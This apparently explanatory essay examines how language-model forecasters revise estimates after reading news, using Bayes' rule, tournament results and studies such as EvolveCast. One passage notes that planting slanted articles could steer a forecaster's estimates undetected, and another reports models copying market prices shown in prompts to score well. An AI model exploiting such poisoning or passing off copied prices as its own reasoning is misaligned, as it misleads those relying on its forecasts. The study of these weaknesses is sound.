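# Can a language model forecaster tell evidence from rhetoric in the news?

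## Forecasting questions, language model forecasters and evidence

A language model forecaster is a computer program that reads text, mostly recent news, and estimates the probability of a future event. It is built on a large language model, the kind of system that also runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies, hobbyists and AI laboratories enter these programs in public forecasting contests, where the best programs now do about as well as skilled people. A forecaster's estimate changes as news comes in. Anyone relying on that estimate needs to know whether it changed because of the facts a journalist found or because of the way the journalist wrote them up.

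In April 2023, forecasters were asked whether SpaceX's rocket Starship would lift off before 1 May. The company had its launch licence. A frozen valve had stopped an attempt on 17 April, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised another within days. Suppose a forecaster at 70% could read either of two imaginary articles the next morning. The first reports that engineers have replaced the valve and that the aviation authorities will close the airspace around the launch site on 20 April. The second describes crowds camping on the beach and the rocket gleaming at dawn, and quotes a retired astronaut who calls the flight a turning point for humanity. The forecaster should raise the probability after reading the first article but has hardly any reason to change it after reading the second, even though the second is just as much about Starship and more enjoyable to read.

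We can see the difference by comparing how probable each article would be if the rocket were going to fly in time and if it were not. Authorities close airspace for nearly every launch that goes ahead, and also for some that engineers then call off. If the reporter would get that story with probability 0.9 when the rocket is going to fly in time and 0.3 when it is not, the report's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. How many percentage points a ratio of 3 changes a forecast by depends on the starting estimate. The beach article might appear with probability 0.8 either way, which gives a ratio of 1. Evidence is information whose ratio differs from 1, meaning that it is more or less likely to appear if the event is coming than if it is not. Rhetoric is whatever makes a text more convincing without changing the ratio, such as vivid detail or a confident tone.

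Evidence and rhetoric are harder to separate in practice. Editors send reporters to the beach when they expect a launch, so even the colour piece probably has a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. Alarm in the prose of a normally dry agency may also be evidence. A forecaster could reasonably move its forecast by one percentage point after reading the beach article, but not by ten.

### Questions, scores and tournaments

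A forecasting question needs precise rules for its resolution, which is the official settling of the question as yes or no. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes the rules for a question about the Starship rocket. The answer is yes if the rocket leaves the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April. Starship did so on 20 April, and the question resolved yes. The rocket exploded a few minutes into the flight, but this did not affect the resolution because the rules covered only the departure.

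The usual measure of accuracy for such questions is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the estimate and o is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An estimate of 70% for Starship scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, but would have scored 0.49 if the rocket had stayed on the ground. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives exactly 0.25. If the true chance of an event is p, the expected score for reporting f is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is lowest when f equals p, so forecasters do best by reporting their honest estimate.

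In a forecasting tournament, the organisers publish many questions, collect estimates before anyone knows the answers, and score them as the answers become known. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a tournament for bots every four months. In spring 2026 it released a new question every two hours and gave the bots ninety minutes to answer each one. One question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on the platform, worked on 99 of the 297 scored questions. They had three days for each and could talk to one another. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that no bot could copy them.

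About 33% of the yes/no questions that season resolved yes. That is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. A forecaster who answered 33% every time would have scored about 0.22 without reading any news, so a score better than 0.25 does not prove that a forecaster read any.

### How a forecaster gets from a question to an estimate

Most of these programs share a design that goes back to the system Halawi and colleagues built around GPT-4. The model first writes search queries. With one prompt, it writes queries on the question itself. With another, it first splits the question into parts, so that for an election it searches for campaign finances and economic indicators as well as polls. The program then sends the queries to news services and collects the articles, a step known as retrieval.

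Many of those articles are useless, so a cheaper model rates each one for relevance and the program drops the low scorers. To save money, Halawi and colleagues gave this model only the headline and the first 250 words, where a newspaper works hardest to catch a reader. An article counts as relevant if it is on topic, so both Starship articles would pass easily. The cheaper model then condenses each remaining article to the details that bear on the question, and it may or may not keep the crowds on the beach. The fifteen most relevant summaries go to the forecasting model.

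Following a prompt, the model then restates the question, argues for no and for yes, weighs the arguments by importance, and settles on a first estimate. It checks that estimate for over- or underconfidence and against historical base rates. The program repeats this to get six estimates, three from GPT-4 under different prompts and three from a version that the team had trained further on 6,000 pieces of model reasoning. The team chose these pieces because their forecasts had beaten the crowd forecast, which is the combined estimate of many human forecasters. A trimmed mean, which discounts extreme values, combines the six estimates into one. Averaging can remove errors specific to a single run, but not a slant that all six runs picked up from the same summaries.

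On 914 test questions the system scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the human crowd. Halawi and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with the same prompts but without news or further training, and it scored 0.206. Adding news lowered the score to 0.186 and the training lowered it by another 0.007, so news accounted for most of the improvement. As questions neared resolution, the system's score improved more slowly than the crowd's. Halawi and colleagues suspected that the model kept giving hedged forecasts even as the evidence became decisive.

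The systems of 2026 work the same way on a larger scale. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, runs several news and web searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will decide the question, and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus also runs its own simple bots, which search, answer one short prompt five times and submit a combined figure. The published prompt requires the model to note the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer, and to remember that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't include considering how likely a news item would have been if the event were not going to happen, which is the only comparison that separates the two Starship articles.

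### How accurate the systems are

In the latest Metaculus results, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much by chance most of the time (p = 0.935). A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points.

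On a question that resolves yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' estimate to the professionals'. If the professionals had given 70% to something that then happened, bots trailing by 20 points would have given it about 57%, and bots trailing by 0.26 points about 69.8%. The bots did most of their catching up between mid-2025 and spring 2026, by which time the professionals' lead was down to 1.25 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished above every bot in the summer, whereas in spring nine had taken the top nine places.

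ForecastBench, a running test from the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. Each round has 500 questions. A program generates half of them from data series such as share prices, and the other half come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people trade on an event and the price serves as a probability. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system from the company Cassi came top (p = 0.41 for the comparison with superforecasters), followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

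The Institute cautioned that its superforecasters had last given estimates in 2024, so the comparison rests on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their estimates, whereas they normally do best in teams that revise as they go. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has a stake in the answer, but the objection is fair. It does not apply to the Metaculus result, where both sides answered the same questions in the same week and the people could confer, so near-parity on short-term questions looks solid.

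### What accuracy leaves open

A model can score well without using the news itself. On ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, models receive the market price along with each market question. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the Institute's own account from October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that several models copied that price. Estimates from GPT-4.5, then the best model on the leaderboard, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Because traders read the news, a copied price does follow the evidence indirectly, but it doesn't show how the model would treat an article.

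*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measures how much this matters for the rankings. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none demonstrably beat it after a correction for running 527 tests. This comparison puts the forecasters at a slight disadvantage, because the scoring uses the price on the day forecasts are due, while the prompts contain a price from ten days earlier. But 204 of 273 leaderboard entries also did no better than a forecaster who submitted the older price unchanged. On an index where answering 50% to every question scores 50, the Institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9.

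Two forecasters came close to beating the market, Cassi's system (p = 0.004 before the correction) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Others had singled out both before Dominus ran the numbers, so the uncorrected figures still count as some evidence. It would be rash to conclude that Cassi's system only copies the market price, and Dominus does not claim that it does, since an estimate that resembles a price may have been reached in another way. When Dominus asked about the scoring, the Institute replied that the current price is the right benchmark because tournament systems have tools and can look it up. The Institute had disclosed the advantage of seeing the price long before its critics raised the issue.

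Combining a language model's forecast with a market price can improve on the price alone. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) covers markets in which people bet on the words speakers will use, for instance on a company's earnings call. A cautious blend of the market price and a model's text-based update of that price consistently beat the price alone. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), models forecast without seeing an outside estimate, and combining the two afterwards brought a measured gain of 0.00153. When the models saw the outside estimate first, the gain fell to 0.00072. Models seem to lose part of what they get from their reading when they have a number to rely on. Leaving the price out of the prompt may not prevent this, since a bot with web search can find a price itself.

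Even where no price is involved, tournament scores are an imprecise measure of how a model reads. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eleven bots on one model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups. The bot that used the news service AskNews averaged 3.23 points a question, and its margin of error overlapped with that of a bot that did no research. Scores on 297 questions don't clearly show whether reading the news helps, so they will not show whether an article's wording swayed the model.

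Under the Brier formula, an estimate ten percentage points away from the probability the evidence supports adds (0.1)², or 0.01, to the expected score on that question. If vivid writing pushes a forecaster ten points off on one question in ten, its average score worsens by 0.001, a third of the standard error that Halawi and colleagues give for their system's result. Someone who planted slanted articles on a handful of questions could therefore steer those estimates without visibly changing the forecaster's leaderboard score. A test for this effect should measure the revision, which is the change in the estimate, in percentage points, from just before the model reads an article to just after.

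## Working out how far news should move an estimate

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of the revision that a piece of news warrants. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it will not:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The forecaster's 70% chance that Starship would lift off in time is equivalent to odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The report on the valve and the airspace had a likelihood ratio of 3, so it triples the odds to 7. Odds of 7 to 1 are a probability of 7/8, so the estimate should rise to 87.5%.

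If the starting estimate is 20%, a fact with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75 and the estimate to 43%. An article that is equally likely to appear either way leaves the estimate at 20%, however well written it is. Near the ends of the scale, the same fact should move the estimate by far fewer percentage points, such as from 2% to 6% or from 90% to 96%.

The change in percentage points is a poor guide to how much weight a forecaster gave the news. Dividing the odds after a revision by the odds before it gives the likelihood ratio implied by the revision. A model that goes from 20% to 30% has used a ratio of about 1.7. One that goes from 90% to 95% has used a ratio of about 2.1, so it gave the news more weight even though its estimate moved only half as far.

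A second piece of news multiplies the odds again, provided the first did not make it more likely to appear. A dozen copies of one agency report fail this condition, so they count as one report. Independent reports can move an estimate quickly, which matters most for rare events. A report with a ratio of 10 raises an estimate of 1% to only 9%, but a second such report raises it to 50%. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, people tend to miss this effect.

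The rule is exact, but the forecaster has to supply the two probabilities. Suppose a fact turns up 60% of the time when an event is going to happen and 20% of the time when it isn't. The ratio is then 3, and a forecaster who started at 20% should move to 43%. If the second probability is really 30%, the ratio is 2, and the forecaster should move only to 33%. Records of similar cases can narrow down the probabilities, but nobody has kept such records for most news, so the forecaster can usually justify only a range.

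### Allowing for the source

Forecasters usually learn of a fact from someone who might be wrong. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that a company files for a stock market listing this quarter at 20%. The chance that the company has already hired banks is 60% if it is going to file this quarter and 20% if it is not. A newspaper then reports that the company has hired banks. This newspaper prints such a story 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false.

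The story can appear because the company hired banks and the newspaper found out, or because the company did not and the newspaper got it wrong. Adding the two possibilities gives:

probability of the report if the filing is coming = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

probability of the report if it is not = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

The report's likelihood ratio is 0.62/0.34, or 1.82, so the estimate should rise to 31%. A forecaster who had seen the banks' contracts would have raised it to 43%, so the risk that the story is false cuts the revision by about half.

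After reading the report, the forecaster should think it 64% likely that the company has hired banks. The right estimate would be 43% if the company has hired them and 11% if it hasn't. Weighting these by 64% and 36% gives an estimate of about 31%. A forecaster who first decides that the story is true and reasons from there will go to 43% and overreact by 12 points.

False stories do more damage here than missed ones. If the newspaper printed only 2% of false stories, the ratio would be 2.8 and the estimate would go to 41%. If it instead printed 45% of the true stories and 10% of the false ones, the ratio would still be 1.82, because only the proportion between the two rates matters. A report from a slow, cautious outlet that misses most stories can therefore be better evidence than one from a quick outlet that misses few.

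The calculation also assumes that the newspaper's mistakes are unrelated to the filing. If companies that are about to list feed rumours to the press, even false stories become more common before a real filing, and the report should move the estimate more.

### Wording, silence and argument as evidence

Hedged wording often shows how sure the writer is. Suppose another newspaper reports that the company "may have hired banks", a sentence it prints 30% of the time when the company has hired them and 20% of the time when it has not. The ratio falls to 1.18 and the estimate rises only to 23%, compared with 31% after the first newspaper's flat statement. A forecaster should therefore respond to the word "may", and a tester who deletes it to make an article sound more confident has changed the evidence.

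Hedges are vague, which makes it harder to judge how much to respond. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) cites research in which "might happen" could mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. Some outlets hedge everything on their lawyers' advice, so a forecaster can learn nothing from their hedges. A forecaster therefore needs to know the outlet's habits, which reporters rarely explain in their articles.

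An official's choice of words can also be evidence. Suppose a spokeswoman has described a licence as "under review" for two months and today describes it as "in the final stage of review". If she would use the new phrase with probability 0.4 when the licence is due this month and 0.1 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 4. A summary that reports only that the review continues would omit this evidence. But if a chief executive promises a launch "within days" every month, another such promise is hardly any evidence that the launch is near.

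Missing news can also be evidence. The probability that the first newspaper prints nothing about the banks is 0.38 if the filing is coming and 0.66 if it is not. The ratio is 0.58, so the estimate should fall from 20% to 13% if nothing is printed. The full drop is justified only if the forecaster would have seen the story. If a program's search finds such stories half the time, an empty result should lower its estimate only to 17%. Language model forecasters get only the articles that were written, so they have to infer which stories are missing.

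An argument can justify revising an estimate even if it adds no new facts. Suppose earlier articles mentioned that a company's audit takes eight weeks and that the auditors started on 10 February. A columnist then points out that the audit will end on 7 April, after the quarter has closed. A perfect reasoner would have worked this out already and would not change its estimate. A real forecaster who had missed it should lower the estimate sharply, but should not lower it again after reading a second column that makes the same point. An equally polished column that uses the same dates to conclude that there is plenty of time should have no effect. To check whether a model is responding to the reasoning or the style, a tester can break one step of the argument and leave the style unchanged.

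A weak argument can count against the side that makes it. If a company's advisers want people to expect a filing but give only a poor reason, they probably don't have a better one.

Because wording is sometimes evidence, anyone who tests a forecaster has to say in advance which wording they think carries no evidence. Quotations, hedges, dates, figures and source names should normally stay as they are. Sentence rhythm, the length of the scene-setting and descriptions of the crowd are safer to vary.

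Suppose the tester tosses a coin to decide whether the model gets an alarmed or a calm version of an article. The tone then has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, because the coin has no connection with the event. But the model isn't told about the coin, and in ordinary news an alarmed tone does sometimes go with real trouble, so a small revision could be sensible. The tester can tell the model that an editor chose the tone at random and see whether the revision disappears. A revision of ten points would be hard to justify whether or not the model is told.

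### Choosing a yardstick for the correct revision

Nobody can look up the correct probability of a real event. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, give the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning the 2016 election at about 70% the day before the vote. The election result could not show whether his estimate was correct. Testers therefore have to choose a substitute for the correct probability, and every substitute is imperfect.

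Problems with known probabilities have exact answers. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024), 500 people saw a card that a computer had drawn from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and had to estimate which deck it came from. They knew how many cards of each suit were in each deck, so Bayes' rule gave the right answer. The researchers could make the evidence as weak or as strong as they liked by changing those numbers.

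This is the only measure that can show an error in a single revision, but it sacrifices realism. Augenblick and his co-authors worried that people treat such problems like a maths exam. A language model might do the same. It could recognise the textbook problem and apply the formula, then be misled by the crowds on the beach in the next article.

As a compromise, the researchers asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning as a described game went on. The fans saw no probabilities, and the researchers took the correct answers from a statistical model built on data from real games. A similar test should be possible for news wherever there are records of many similar events, though this would rule out most political questions.

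The most direct check on real questions is to compare the model's estimates with outcomes, but this takes many questions. If a model revises to 43% on a hundred questions, about 43 of the events should happen, with a standard error of five events. That is precise enough to detect a model that should have stopped at 31%. Detecting a bias of two percentage points would require a standard error of one point, which would take about 2,450 questions. This check also tests only the final estimate, not the revision. A model that starts ten points too low and then overreacts by ten points would pass because the two errors cancel.

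The easiest method is to label each article by whether it should raise the estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. People can often agree on this even when they can't agree on a number. But overreaction and underreaction can't be detected from these labels. In the card experiment, nearly all the participants moved their estimates in the right direction but by widely different amounts, so almost all of them would have got full marks on a test of direction alone.

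Labels are more useful when the right answer is no change. If two articles contain the same facts and differ only in empty wording, both should move the estimate by the same amount, apart from the noise floor (the change that occurs when the same question is asked again with no new information). The tester can then detect an effect of rhetoric without knowing how far the facts should have moved the estimate.

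Market prices are available for every minute, and traders back them with real money. But a price responds to everything traders learned in that minute, so it is hard to attribute the change to one article. Prices reflect what traders want as well as what they believe. Investors will pay extra for a contract that pays out in a crash, much as homeowners pay for fire insurance, and the price then overstates the probability of a crash. Markets can also be biased, as some on the war in Ukraine have been.

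Prices can also overreact and underreact. Augenblick and his co-authors studied betting on about 260,000 sporting events and the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. They compared how much the prices moved with how much uncertainty the moves removed. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the two match on average. A price that rises by three points and then falls back by three has moved without reducing uncertainty. The prices moved too much early on, when news reveals little about the outcome, and too little near the end, so a model that matched them perfectly would have made the same errors. For the S&P 500 options, the change came about two weeks before the contracts expired.

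Crowd forecasts aren't affected by traders' demand for insurance, and averaging many people's forecasts improves accuracy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which covers 38 questions about technology and global risks, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it showed no advantage over a simple rule that extended the current trend. Forecasters can also err in the same direction. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI reached that level in July 2025.

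A crowd's revisions are a less reliable guide than its estimates, because many of its members do not keep following the question. The forecasters Atanasov and colleagues studied made two forecasts per question on average, and half of the questions stayed open for at least 81 days. The morning after important news, a crowd's forecast still includes many estimates made before it, so a model that reacted fully and correctly would appear to overreact by comparison. EvolveCast, a test of how language models revise their forecasts, compares their revisions with people's, so its results depend on how well people revise.

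### How people revise their forecasts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Griffin proposed in 1992 that people confuse two properties of evidence. Its strength is how extreme it looks, such as the warmth of a letter of recommendation. Its weight is how much trust it deserves, such as the credibility of the letter's writer. According to Tversky's summary of the work in *Decision Under Conflict* (1992), people focus on strength and pay too little attention to weight. They become overconfident when striking evidence comes from a poor source, and underconfident when dull evidence comes from a good one.

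Tversky and Griffin demonstrated this with samples, where strength is the proportion and weight is the sample size. Suppose one deck is 60% diamonds and 40% spades, another is 40% diamonds and 60% spades, and each card is returned before the next draw. Drawing three diamonds in three draws is 3.4 times as likely with the first deck as with the second. Drawing twelve diamonds in twenty is 5.1 times as likely, although 60% looks much less impressive than 100%. Similarly, three furious voters in a news report may impress a reader more than a poll with a narrow lead, and the writer can choose which voters to include.

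In *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*, Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) found that the strength and weight of information affected both traders' confidence and prices in laboratory markets, so trading may not remove the error.

The card experiment measured how the size of people's revisions depends on the likelihood ratio. Augenblick and colleagues found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. The change came when the card had a 64% chance of matching the deck, which is a ratio of about 1.8. For the weakest evidence, people behaved as if it were twice as strong as it was. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

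perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, ignoring its sign. If the curve held for news, people would respond almost perfectly to the newspaper report about the banks, because its ratio of 1.82 is at the crossing point. They would treat a ratio of 20 as if it were about 7.6, and go from 20% to 66% when they should go to 83%. They would treat a colour piece with a ratio of 1.05 as if its ratio were 1.09, and raise an estimate of 70% by nearly two points instead of one.

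Augenblick and his co-authors favour the explanation that people know which way to move but are unsure how far, so they settle on a medium-sized revision to be safe. The basketball fans, much like the card players, made too much of a basket in the first quarter and too little of one in the fourth. Practice helped, and participants who said they followed the news more closely overreacted less to weak evidence.

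In the card experiment, the researchers told some participants that a card was equally likely to be nearly worthless or fairly strong evidence, which resembles a report from a source of unknown quality. The right answer was 65.6%, and people averaged about 61% or 62%. When participants could buy cards before guessing, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Someone who collects fifteen loosely related articles may be making the same mistake.

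*The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) reports that people underreacted to evidence when they judged a hidden state of affairs, but overreacted to the same evidence when they revised a forecast of a future outcome that depended on that state. Carnegie Mellon University's *Economists Examine How People Infer, Revise Beliefs in Face of New Information* attributes most of the gap to people using different rules of thumb for the two tasks. The crossing point at 1.8 may not apply to forecasting questions, because guessing which deck a card came from is a judgement about a hidden state.

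Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, add that people who neglect several features of a problem at once can overreact to both weak and strong evidence. The direction of people's errors seems to depend on the task, so a tester can't correct all human revisions with a single adjustment.

### What happens in real tournaments

The best evidence from actual forecasting comes from Atanasov and colleagues, who followed 515 people across 481 questions in a tournament from 2011 to 2015. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. People who made small, frequent revisions had an average Brier score of 0.146, against 0.216 for those who made large, infrequent ones. These scores are half the published figures, to match the usual scale from 0 to 1. The average revision was 20 percentage points overall and 11 among superforecasters,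 who made five forecasts per question instead of two.

To test whether forecasters should revise their estimates less, the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with smaller or larger revisions. Shrinking each revision by up to 30% made the scores as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, and 25% with smaller ones. People who revised by small amounts did well mainly because their first estimates were good and left less to correct. People who revised often also followed more news links, and their accuracy improved as the question went on.

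Re-entering an unchanged estimate was associated with worse accuracy, so not revising isn't a sign of skill either. A language model that hardly reacts to news might have started with an excellent estimate or might not be reading the news properly, and we can't tell which from the size of its revisions.

The same study also compared movement with the reduction in uncertainty, and found that the average forecaster's estimates moved too much. Only the people who made small revisions had about the right amount of movement. The recalculation had suggested slight underreaction, but it scored only the last forecast on each question, so both results can be true. Forecasters may overreact to minor news for weeks and still revise too little when something decisive happens, as one would expect from the card experiment. A tester who reports a single figure for overreaction could miss both errors.

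These findings come from geopolitical questions, where news tends to arrive gradually. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for drug trials or sport, where one result can justify a very large revision.

The tournament forecasters were reacting mostly to events, whereas the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested how much argument could change forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and paid them for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

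To move from 1% to 6%, a superforecaster would have needed arguments with a combined likelihood ratio of about 6. Superforecasters evidently did not find the arguments they heard in four months of discussion that strong. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been updating on evidence by Bayes' rule. They think it more likely that participants looked for support for what they already believed, since they would not face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades.

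That may be right, but the result has other possible causes. An argument that both sides already know shouldn't change anyone's estimate, and many of the specialists had thought about these risks for years. Several participants also blamed the format when they discussed the announcement online. They described hurried notes, replies that took more than a week, and written threads in which people couldn't find the source of a disagreement. The outcomes also don't show who should have changed their minds, because people's accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks.

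In the Institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered people's estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. Anyone who measures how far news moves an estimate, in people or in models, should therefore ask for the estimate in the same form before and after the news.

People change their minds more readily in ordinary debates, though not always for reasons that a forecaster should copy. On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and award a badge to any reply that changes it. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) had a language model label the replies by the strategies they used, then checked which strategies predicted a badge. Conceding a point was the best predictor of winning one (coefficient +0.86), followed by showing empathy (+0.39).

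Appeals to logic and evidence had a coefficient of −0.16 (p = 0.029). Because the analysis covered ten strategies, a result of that size could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that these appeals did not help than that they did harm. The label may also have covered both replies that used evidence properly and replies that merely mentioned it. The study was observational, so concessions may look persuasive only because people concede more to someone who is already wavering.

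Freeborn and colleagues suggest that their result is not a defeat for reason, because a concession or a kind word can make someone willing to consider evidence they would otherwise dismiss. A concession can also be evidence itself. If a company's spokesman admits that the audit is running late, the admission has a high likelihood ratio, because he would have preferred not to make it. But a columnist's sympathy for both sides of the listing doesn't make the filing any more or less likely. A model that moves its estimate further after reading the sympathetic version is making an error, even if most people would do the same.

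## Comparing a model's revisions with those of human forecasters

To measure how much a model revises its estimate, a tester asks it the same forecasting question twice. The first prompt gives a date and no news, and the second gives a later date and one news item from that day. The tester then compares the model's revision with the change in a crowd forecast between the same dates. Crowd forecasts are an imperfect benchmark, partly because many forecasters stop updating, but they exist for thousands of real questions.

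The second question should go in a separate call, so that the model's first answer is not in its context. In one long conversation, a model might repeat its earlier number for consistency, or change it because being asked again suggests that something has happened. Many working forecasters keep notes from one day to the next, so the test is also worth running in a single conversation.

The later date can also change the estimate by itself. Suppose a model gives a 20% chance on 1 February that a company will file for a listing by the end of March. On 1 March, after reading that the company has hired banks, it gives 12%. A month without a filing is a good reason to lower the estimate, so the drop doesn't show that the model took the hiring as bad news. Without the article, it might have given 6%. A third call to the model, with the later date and no article, would show the effect of the date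 alone.

### How much estimates move when nothing is new

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model can give a different estimate each time it is asked the same question. The tester has to measure this variation before attributing any change in the estimate to the news.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a forecaster built on a small model (7 billion parameters) twice on the same questions with the same news available. Each estimate was the median of five attempts, but the two estimates for a question still differed by 6 percentage points on average, and 12% of the forecasts crossed 50% between runs.

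Stronger models are noisy too. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked three models from 2026 to forecast share price movements. They fixed a direction for each question in advance and looked at the forecasts that pointed the other way. A second run, with nothing new in the prompt, reversed 17% of these forecasts. Many of the forecast movements were close to zero, so a tiny change was enough to reverse them. On yes/no questions from prediction markets, only 5% of such forecasts reversed.

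When Zhang and Stadie inserted a genuine news article, 17% of the market forecasts crossed 50% in one direction or the other. But 7% crossed without any new information, so not all of the 17% was due to the article.

A noise floor of 6 points is compatible with repeats accounting for only a small share of the variance in a model's forecasts. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make each of 6,075 survey forecasts three times, and about 96% of the variance lay between survey responses, not between repeats. If a model's estimates on different questions have a standard deviation of 25 points, and repeats account for 4% of the variance, two runs on the same question will still differ by almost 6 points on average.

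A tester can reduce the noise by repeating both calls. If the noise follows a bell curve, an average gap of 6 points gives a single revision a standard error of about 7.5 points. Averaging 14 runs before the news and 14 after it reduces the standard error to 2 points.

Random rises and falls also cancel out when a tester averages revisions over many questions, but only if the average keeps the plus and minus signs. If the tester averages the sizes of the revisions instead, a rise and a fall both count as movement, and a model that ignored the news completely would appear to revise its estimates by 6 points.

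### EvolveCast

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026) built EvolveCast by applying the before-and-after procedure to 203 yes/no questions from Metaculus. Each question had at least 100 individual forecasts and first appeared after October 2023.

The team used the comments under each question to find out when news had arrived. For each comment of reasonable length, they searched Google for articles from the week before it and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs, about eight per question. The team checked 20 pairs by hand and found that 18 of the articles were relevant. The models saw only the title and headline.

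Yuan and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Three were small versions of DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer, and three were ordinary models from the same families. Each model rated how likely the event was from 1 ("extremely unlikely") to 10 ("almost certain"), once as of the day the question opened and once as of the day of the news. The team then converted the ratings to probabilities.

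Directional agreement is the share of pairs in which the model's and the crowd's forecasts both rose, both fell or both stayed the same. The best model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, agreed with the crowd in 35% of pairs. Choosing among the three directions at random would give 33%, and four of the six models scored only 22% to 26%. Reasoning seemed to help, since the non-reasoning model of the same size and family scored 26%.

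The main measure of how far the models' revisions differed in size from the crowd's is the mean squared error, the average of (model's revision − crowd's revision)². The best model's error was 0.0232, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 15 percentage points. Yuan and colleagues also measured each model's distance from the crowd before and after the news, and found that all six were, on average, further away afterwards.

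The team also tried estimating a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, and the results were about as poor. This is not very surprising, since those probabilities partly reflect how predictable the wording is.

Giving the models more information did not help much either. In one variation, the three reasoning models received all the earlier headlines as well as the latest. In another, they received the latest headline and the crowd's forecast. The table shows how often each model revised its forecast in the same direction as the crowd.

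| Reasoning model | Latest headline | All headlines so far | Latest headline and crowd forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 35% | 32% | 31% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 34% | 30% | 31% |

Agreement clearly improved only when the team stopped asking for probabilities. When they asked instead whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the Llama model's agreement rose from about 34% to 49%. A single answer avoids subtracting one noisy number from another. Yuan and colleagues take the improvement as proof that the headlines contained usable information and that the models failed to turn it into numbers. That may explain part of the improvement, but the two larger models also answered "still" (no change) very often. If the crowd often stayed still, those answers would have raised the models' agreement without any better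 understanding of the headlines.

### Whether the models revised too little

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models revise their forecasts too conservatively. They suggest, but did not test, that what a model learned in training outweighs a short news item in the prompt. Their results show that these models' revisions bore little relation to the crowd's, but not that the revisions were too small.

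The crowd often had much more information than the model. The first estimate always dates from the day the question opened, so by the eighth headline the crowd's revision reflects everything that had happened since then, while the model was given only one headline. A sensible model would usually revise its estimate less than the crowd did. The runs with all the headlines are a fairer comparison, and the models did no better in those, so the difference in information can't be the whole explanation. But even eight headlines leave out most of what forecasters could read, including one another's comments.

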